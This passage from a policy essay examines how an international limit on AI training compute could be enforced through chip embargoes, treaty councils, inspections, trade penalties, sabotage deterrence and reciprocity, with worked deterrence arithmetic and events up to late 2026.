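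Chips wear out too slowly to solve this problem. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and the country could not replace them, 590,000 of the million would still work after five years. The number would take 66 years to fall below 1,000, which is still almost enough to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month. The country would also lose spare parts and technical support, which might raise the failure rate. At 30 percent a year, the number would fall to 1,000 in about 19 years.

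The senders could act much faster against chips that the target rents abroad. If 300,000 of the target's million chips were in foreign data centres, the operators could cut off its access within hours, and it would lose 30 percent of its computing power. In the example without domestic production, an embargo on new chips would take about five months to create a shortfall of the same size. Disconnection could also interrupt a banned run that was using rented chips.

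### Denial and punishment

A chip embargo can work by denial or by punishment. Denial keeps a state's stock of chips too small to complete a banned training run. Punishment leaves a state that completes one with fewer chips afterwards than it would otherwise have had.

Denial can be added to the deterrence condition with one more term:

d × a × C > q × G

Here q is the chance that the state can finish the run. With the earlier figures for detection (d = 0.9), the cost of sanctions (C = 10) and the gain from the breach (G = 4), a state that is certain to finish will hold back only if it thinks the chance of action (a) is above 44 percent. If a shortage of chips reduces q to 0.5, the threshold falls to 22 percent. This assumes the state would face sanctions even if its attempt failed.

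An embargo on AI chips has to begin before a state breaches the training limit, and whether it can prevent the breach depends on where states set that limit. A run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 290,000 H100s for 100 days, and an early embargo might keep many countries below that number. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 290 for the same time. China and many companies elsewhere already have far more than that, so stopping them from doing that run would mean monitoring or removing chips they already own.

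Other countries can cut off a government's chip supply after it breaches the limit, but the threat deters only a government that values future chips more than the forbidden model. A government that expected the model to give it a decisive lead might accept several years without new chips. It might also expect the model to help its engineers design better chips.

Cutting off a country's chips to keep it weak also leaves less to threaten it with if it breaks an agreement. American officials gave a similar reason for not imposing sanctions on Russia before it invaded Ukraine. The November rule involves the same trade-off, because Chinese companies that lose access to rented chips have less computing power now but more reason to rely on chips in China that no foreign government can switch off.

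### What the senders lose and how China responds

Chip companies bear much of the direct cost to the countries imposing the sanction. Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or 13 percent of its revenue. In April 2025 the United States began requiring licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China under earlier controls, and the company took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. ASML made more than a third of its 2024 sales in China.

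Losses on this scale give companies a reason to lobby against controls and allied governments a reason to delay their own. Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the United States must rally its partners to keep critical equipment from China. A Senate bill goes further and, according to Tang, would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

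China can also retaliate by restricting exports. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets and some chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and some foreign carmakers soon had to stop production lines.

That October China announced much wider controls. They would have applied to some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the foreign direct product rule applies to goods made with American technology. China suspended them for a year when Trump and Xi agreed a truce, and in return the United States suspended a new rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. China gained this concession largely by threatening controls it never fully applied. Italy had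 no comparable leverage over the League's main members in 1935, apart from the danger that it would start a war.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The controls would restrict companies from installing certain models overseas, but not from letting foreigners use them through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

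These controls would probably hurt other countries less than a loss of rare earths, because foreign companies have alternatives to Chinese AI and can keep using open models they have downloaded. The controls could still make it harder for Chinese companies to expand abroad. They also give China something to trade away in negotiations.

China has also refused some chips it could still buy. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. This gave Chinese chipmakers more customers at home and reduced the harm a later embargo could do. The sanctions of the 1930s also encouraged self-sufficiency, although China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022.

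### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States has tried to broaden support for its controls through Pax Silica, a group it leads that aims to make technology supply chains more secure. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists 24 member countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan, and notes that critics see the initiative as unfocused and object that it is not binding.

On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They agreed to protect sensitive technology from illicit transfer and to set up five working groups. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the declaration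 creates no trade bans or treaty-like obligations.

The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) gives a similar assessment in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). The signatories have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding joint limits on exports to China. The declaration's first ten signatories did not include the Netherlands, where ASML is based, or Taiwan, where TSMC is based. The Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign that week, but some EU members worried that the American rules were too broad and might limit Europe's freedom to set its own.

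China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" groups in AI. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the declaration a blockade of the supply chain and said it would make the signatories' own companies lose markets. Sales figures for Nvidia and ASML support the point about markets, but the declaration bans nothing, so "blockade" is an exaggeration.

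### Restrictions without an agreed rule

American chip controls differ from collective sanctions because China and the United States have no agreement to limit training compute. League members, by contrast, cut off trade with Italy after it broke promises it had made to them in the Covenant. The November rule is meant to make it harder for companies from certain countries to train advanced models, while American companies remain free to train models of any size.

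The United States has also not offered to sell China more chips if it stops large training runs, so the controls give China no reason to stop them. A compute agreement could guarantee chips to states that accepted monitoring, and could cut off states that broke the limit. The United States would first have to relax some of its present controls, and would lose part of the advantage they were meant to protect.

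The supply chain would also be much harder to use against the United States. American companies design the leading chips and already own a large share of those in use. To stop new deliveries, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to cut off an ally that helps defend them and is one of their most important customers. An agreement that relied on chip embargoes would therefore threaten China far more than the United States, and China would have good reason to ask for a different penalty that applied to both countries.

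## Who would judge and punish under a compute agreement

A compute agreement would need a penalty that both China and the United States could face, and someone to decide when it applied. Some proposals give this decision to an international council, while others leave it to each government.

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and have the United States and China decide jointly. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains the same ban but sets up a larger council. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which a developer would have to pause only if government testers found its model too dangerous.

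Two other proposals rely on trade. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues suggest an international body to certify whether countries regulate AI properly. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggests that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits and stop other countries from undercutting them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers can restrain one another by threatening sabotage, even without a treaty.

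| Proposal | Who decides there is a breach | Main penalty | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China together, or one party acting alone | Sanctions, loss of chips, sabotage or attack | No AI chips, and the same risk of attack |
| If Anyone Builds It | A majority of 15 states, or one party acting alone | The same | The same |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | National AI safety institutes | A pause, which each state enforces at home | Trade and shared benefits encourage them to join |
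| Trager's certification | An international body | Loss of trade in AI products and chips | The same as for a member that loses its certificate |
| Chips for Peace | The member governments | Loss of shared benefits | Export controls |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Each rival for itself | Sabotage or attack | No difference, since there are no members |

### A council of two

In Scher and colleagues' draft, an Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its only founding members. The Council acts by consensus, so either country can block a decision. A technical body does the daily monitoring, and each Council member can also veto that body's decisions.

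Other governments have no vote. They can report suspicions and suggest amendments, but the Council can ignore the suggestions or rewrite the agreement for everyone. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects who leads in AI, and they expect a small council to adapt the rules faster. They would allow more states to join the Council, though each new member would add another veto.

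A veto can help or hinder enforcement, depending on what happens when the Council cannot agree. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors before it starts, so either country's inspectors can block it. Disagreement therefore favours restraint, much as it favoured sanctions when the UN Security Council voted on sanctions relief for Iran.

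Under the draft, a country suspected of cheating could block an inspection of its own sites. Suppose American intelligence finds what looks like a secret Chinese data centre. The United States can ask for a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice. China would have to admit them within 24 hours of the Council calling for the inspection, but the Council can do so only by consensus, and China is a member. Under Article 15 of the Covenant, the votes of the disputing parties did not count. The draft has no such rule, so China could presumably also block a finding that it had cheated.

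| Decision | If one founding member objects | Whom this helps |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The run does not start | The side that wants restraint |
| Raise the threshold for good | The threshold stays where it is | The side that wants restraint |
| Keep an emergency cut in the threshold beyond 30 days | The cut lapses | The side that wants to train |
| Inspect a suspected site | Nobody inspects it | The suspect |
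| Find a violation and call for sanctions | The Council makes no finding | The accused |
| Condemn a party for an unjustified attack | The Council does not condemn it | The attacker, if it is a founding member |

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has the opposite default. Its inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop them, and the two states in the dispute do not vote. Copying this rule would remove the most damaging veto in the draft, but it might not lead to many inspections, since no member of the convention had requested a challenge inspection by 2025.

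The draft from If Anyone Builds It decides on inspections by majority vote, so no single state can veto one. Its council has seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, and eight votes are enough to order an inspection. Six members could still prevent a vote by staying away, because the council needs ten for a quorum. A bigger obstacle is that thirteen other governments could send inspectors into American or Chinese data centres over the owner's objection. The great powers would not join the UN on such terms, and Scher and colleagues' version seems closer to what the United States and China might accept.

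Under both drafts, a government accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council then acts at once, inspectors could arrive about a week after the complaint. That is soon enough to interrupt a month-long run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s, but too late to interrupt the same run on 10,000, which would take about three days. Neither draft allows more than 20 challenge inspections a year in one country unless its council changes the limit. If a country had 2,000 buildings that might hide a small data centre, inspectors could visit at most 1 percent of them in a year, so they would need good intelligence about where to look.

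The Council's veto over judgements would matter less if each of the two founding members could act on its own evidence, as Scher and colleagues expect. The technical body must give both governments everything it learns, and each runs its own verification effort. Between the two founders, the draft agreement therefore resembles the League after 1921, when every government judged for itself. The system would be much stronger against a smaller country, because the two governments could agree on a violation in a day and do most of the punishing themselves. The League's threats also worked best against small states that no great power wanted to protect.

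### Giving up chips on the way out

A government that wants to break the limit could first try to leave the agreement. Both drafts allow this if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, but it must give a year's notice. During that year it has to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making more.

This clause goes much further than earlier arms control treaties. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, kept its nuclear facilities and tested a bomb in 2006. Scher and colleagues want to prevent a repeat, but a government determined to train a banned model would have little reason to surrender the chips it needed. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China dismantling much of its computing industry because it no longer trusted the other. The clause would mostly make a state's refusal to give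 up its chips a further breach of the agreement.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger arrangements that they left out of the draft. Each side could install switches that let the other permanently disable its chips, or the parties could put important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Another option is to build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing the chips' licences.

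Renewable licences would extend an embargo to chips that a country had already installed. If every chip needed a new licence each month, a violator denied renewal would lose its computing power within a month. A rival could use the same control during an unrelated quarrel to shut down hospitals or banks that used AI. Engineers would also have to make the locks that enforce the licences secure against a government with physical access to the chips.

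### Permission to attack

Article XII of Scher and colleagues' draft lets one party act against any state on "credible evidence" that it is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try. The party may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. Except in an emergency, it must first try other measures, such as sanctions. It has to explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not annex territory. The Council reviews the action after it has begun.

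The draft also removes the need to prove a violator's intent, because Article II presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond the agreed limits aims at superintelligence. The Geneva Protocol of 1924 used a similar presumption to identify aggressors. The presumption saves time, but a training run just over 10^24 FLOP could then lead to a military attack. The draft requires force to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacker is the first to judge whether it is.

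The legal basis for using force is weak. Scher and colleagues cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, every member of the Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn the attack. Members of a new treaty could consent to force in advance, but the treaty could not remove the rights of countries that never signed.

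All parties also promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. A government that had broken the ban would have little reason to keep this promise while another country bombed its data centres, and one that had complied would see the attack as aggression. Between two nuclear powers, retaliation in either case could start a much larger war.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of such attacks already exists. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to dominating its rivals through AI, they would sabotage its project, perhaps by quietly corrupting its training runs and, if that failed, by attacking its power supply or data centres. Each government would know this and hold back. To make the situation more stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that governments spell out how they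 would escalate, build large data centres far from cities and make their projects easier for rivals to inspect.

In 2025 Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that MAIM would probably not work. A rival might not see a dangerous project in time, agree on when it had become intolerable, or be sure sabotage would delay it for long. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation also criticised the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which mainly discourages countries from using weapons they already have, whereas MAIM requires a country to attack a rival for developing something. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence can work without perfectly clear limits and that governments can clarify them by talking.

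The reply is reasonable for very large projects. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes 100,000 H100s about 290 days, which gives rivals time to find the site and decide what to do. It is much less convincing for a 10^24 FLOP run in an ordinary-looking building. Rivals also have to sabotage the project before the developer copies the finished model elsewhere. With a treaty threshold, both sides could at least know where the limit was, so MAIM and a compute agreement might support each other.

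Force could still make verification worse, as the June 2025 strikes did in Iran. A state whose declared data centres were attacked would have good reason to hide the next ones.

### Safety institutes and trade penalties

Scholefield and colleagues would avoid most of these dangers by asking less of governments at first. Under their proposal, companies could train models above a compute threshold if they accepted audits of the models and of their own security and management. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and judge the risk. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause.

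Scholefield and colleagues list earlier proposals to begin regulation at 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Leaving the threshold to the institutes lets governments sign before resolving this disagreement, but it also leaves them unsure what they are agreeing to.

The institutes belong to national governments, which makes them awkward judges. Some tests require access to a model's internal workings, which an institute may get only for models developed in its own country. The United States and China would therefore each have to trust a body from the other country to judge that country's models. China had no single official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote in 2025, although five organisations did parts of the work. The treaty also makes each state responsible for enforcing a pause at home, but it has no provision for a state that refuses.

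The institutes could not simply certify that a model was safe, either. Small changes in a test's instructions can alter the results, and testers cannot imagine every way a model might cause harm. If a test was inconclusive, the outcome would depend on who had to prove what. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, wants tests convincing enough for policymakers to accept as a reason to stop development, so an inconclusive result would let the work continue. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers prove that their models were safe, so an inconclusive result would stop the work.

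Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organisation that would judge governments instead of models. It would check whether each country enforced common standards, including licences for training above a compute threshold, and certify those that did. Certified countries would refuse to import products that used AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them AI chips. A country would have to apply these restrictions to keep its own certificate, so a state that helped a violator would risk losing access to certified countries' markets too.

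This would give exporters a reason to press for compliance. It would also deal with outsiders better than the League did, since a country that stepped in to supply the violator could lose more trade than it gained. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties worked better when they concerned trade or finance and had means of enforcement. But governments may sign trade treaties because they already want the trade, so the result does not show that a trade penalty would make them give up something they value more.

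Certification would be least useful against the United States. If the United States lost its certificate, other governments would have to cut their own companies off from the American AI they depend on. That is a bigger sacrifice than ending oil sales to Italy, which League members refused to do. The certification plan also covers only civilian AI, so a government could comply with it while its army trained a dangerous model.

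O'Keefe's Chips for Peace relies more on rewards. Members would share the benefits of safe AI widely, to give countries outside the group a reason to join. The proposal's name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology, which led to the creation of the IAEA.

Atoms for Peace also shows the danger of sharing equipment. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. Shared chips could be misused in the same way, so members might do better to share remote access to computing power instead.

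Because the United States and its allies would start the group, they could agree more easily than a council that included China. But the group would exclude the country whose AI they most wanted to limit, unless China later accepted rules that its rivals had written. The group would also have trouble presenting its penalties as impartial. Scher and colleagues avoid this by including China from the start, which gives it a veto.

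Taiwan complicates every version, because an agreement would need its chipmakers to cooperate, but China claims the island as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan adopt the rules without formally joining. Taiwan already does something similar for nuclear technology, accepting IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

### When ending compliance is punishment enough

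American and Soviet negotiators designed arms control treaties that included no court or economic penalty. If one side cheated, the other could stop complying. International law allows this, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) confirms that a state may suspend or end a two-state treaty if the other state seriously breaches it.

The threat is believable because the injured side usually wants to rearm once its rival does. It does not have to persuade fifty governments to give up trade, and no outside supplier can weaken the response. The League's members had no comparable threat, because Italy gained from invading Ethiopia whether or not Britain kept its own promise not to invade.

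This kind of pressure helped reverse at least one Soviet violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed such radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards. The United States later said it could not conclude new treaties on strategic weapons while the radar stood. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States could tolerate six years of argument because an unfinished radar gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage.

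Reciprocity did less to preserve the informal pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958. The Soviet Union prepared a large series of tests and started it on 1 September 1961. The United States answered with an underground test two weeks later, but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until the following April. By then the Soviet Union had exploded the most powerful bomb ever built. The threat of American tests had not deterred the Soviet Union, but its head start did not leave the United States defenceless.

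Whether this threat deters cheating depends mainly on how soon the rival can respond. Cheating does not pay if

gain per month × months before the response < loss per month × months of renewed competition

Suppose a violator gains 3 units a month from a secret training programme until its rival responds, then loses 1 unit a month for three years in the renewed race. If the response takes three months, the violator gains 9 and loses 36, so it does better to comply. If the response takes a year, the gain and loss are both 36, and any longer delay makes cheating worthwhile.

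This calculation changes if a head start might be decisive. Suppose a decisive lead is worth 100 and makes the rival's response irrelevant. Cheating is then worthwhile if the chance of winning such a lead is above about 20 percent, even if the rival responds after three months. Reciprocity can therefore enforce a limit between governments that expect AI to give them gradual advantages, but it is much weaker between governments that expect the first superintelligence to decide the contest.

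Both sides must also be able to restart quickly. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their chips in monitored facilities, which makes a fast response possible but shortens the violator's breakout time. The research restrictions they propose would slow the response if a country's engineers had spent years on other work.

A more basic difficulty is that resuming training would recreate the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. A government that feared superintelligence no matter who built it would gain little by racing a violator, so its threat to race would be hard to believe. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret foreign project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that mainly feared falling behind militarily would threaten to race more readily.

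Governments could respond in smaller steps. After Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in February 2023, the United States began withholding data it had been sharing, but both countries said they would keep to the warhead limits. This allowed the limits to continue without inspections until the treaty expired in February 2026. Under a compute agreement, a government denied access to one site could first close a similar site of its own to inspectors. This would help in disputes over inspections, but it would not take a banned model away from a government that had already trained it.

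### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

By late 2026, governments had begun to discuss the dangers of AI but had not agreed on enforceable limits. Xi Jinping visited Washington for three days that September. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) describes him urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. The two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

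They also began a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House expected the dialogue to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would cover both risks and benefits.

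Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without a human being involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this will work. The two governments also give up little by making this promise, since both have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons.

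Trump and Xi did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls at their Shenzhen meeting (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That position is close to the opposite of a joint limit. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

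These steps resemble the beginning of the path Scher and colleagues sketched a year earlier. In their first stage, the two heads of state declare some uses of AI off limits and their governments start sharing information. In the second, the governments add secure lines of communication and give advance notice of large training runs. They wait until the third to negotiate a binding limit and test the equipment for verifying it. The incident channel belongs roughly to the second stage, but neither government would learn from accident reports how much the other is training.

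American officials have also opposed giving international organisations power over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". That position rules out something like the fifteen-member council for now. It conflicts less clearly with a bargain between two governments, although Scher and colleagues' technical body would still put foreign inspectors in American data centres.

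On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, in which Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader set of principles called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain will seek support for it during its G20 presidency in 2027. Agreement on disclosure and checks could help with verification later, but these topics do not include a limit on training compute or a punishment for exceeding one.

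AI companies have made a pledge to the White House, but it contains no penalties. Like Cordell Hull's "moral embargo" of 1935, it relies on companies' fear of bad publicity.

### Whether states have a reason to agree

Sceptics can argue that drafting enforcement clauses is premature, because no clause helps if the main powers do not want the limit. The United States would give up a lead that its officials consider vital. China would have to stop while American companies still had better models and more chips. Other countries would accept inspections and lose possible medical and economic benefits under rules that the United States and China could change without them.

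How much enforcement an agreement needs depends on how dangerous its members believe AI to be. Suppose a country that wins the race safely gains 100, one that loses it suffers a loss of 50, and a catastrophe costs every country 1,000. If two equal rivals race, each has an even chance of winning. If neither does, both stay at zero. The results for different beliefs about the chance of catastrophe are:

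| Chance of catastrophe | What each government prefers | What an agreement needs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.4% | A race to joint restraint | Some other benefit that makes restraint worthwhile |
| 2.4% to 9.1% | Joint restraint to a race, but winning alone to both | Detection and punishment |
| Above 9.1% | Joint restraint to everything else | Confidence that the other side has stopped |

Above 9.1 percent, neither government would build the system if it were sure the other had stopped. Each would still race if it thought the other was racing, because the danger would be the same either way and racing would give it a chance of winning. An agreement would then depend mainly on verification and much less on threats of punishment.

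Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should make leaders stop. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task. In the example, 10 percent is just enough. But if leaders count a catastrophe as a loss of 300 instead of 1,000, perhaps because they expect it after they have left office, the upper boundary rises to 25 percent. At 10 percent they would still want to cheat, so the agreement would need strong penalties.

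Governments may also disagree about the size of the risk. If one puts it at 1 percent and the other at 15, the more worried government has to offer the other something in return for its agreement, such as chips or trade. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025. They expect this to change as leaders learn more about the danger, which is possible, but their draft cannot ensure it.

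A country that is behind can sometimes accept a limit that keeps it behind. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to Britain or the United States, partly because an unrestricted race would have left it further behind. The limits held for more than a decade, until Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. China might accept a limit on AI training compute for a similar reason, especially if the agreement gave it more chips for permitted uses, but it would be less likely to accept if it expected to catch up soon.

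Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that governments could sign even if they disagree about the risk. A government that doubts the danger can sign expecting that its pause will never apply, while a more worried one is promised a pause if evidence of danger appears. Scher and colleagues would object that the pause could come too late. Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so the evidence that convinces governments might come from tests of a model that is already dangerous. Governments would then have to control every copy of that model as well as future training runs.
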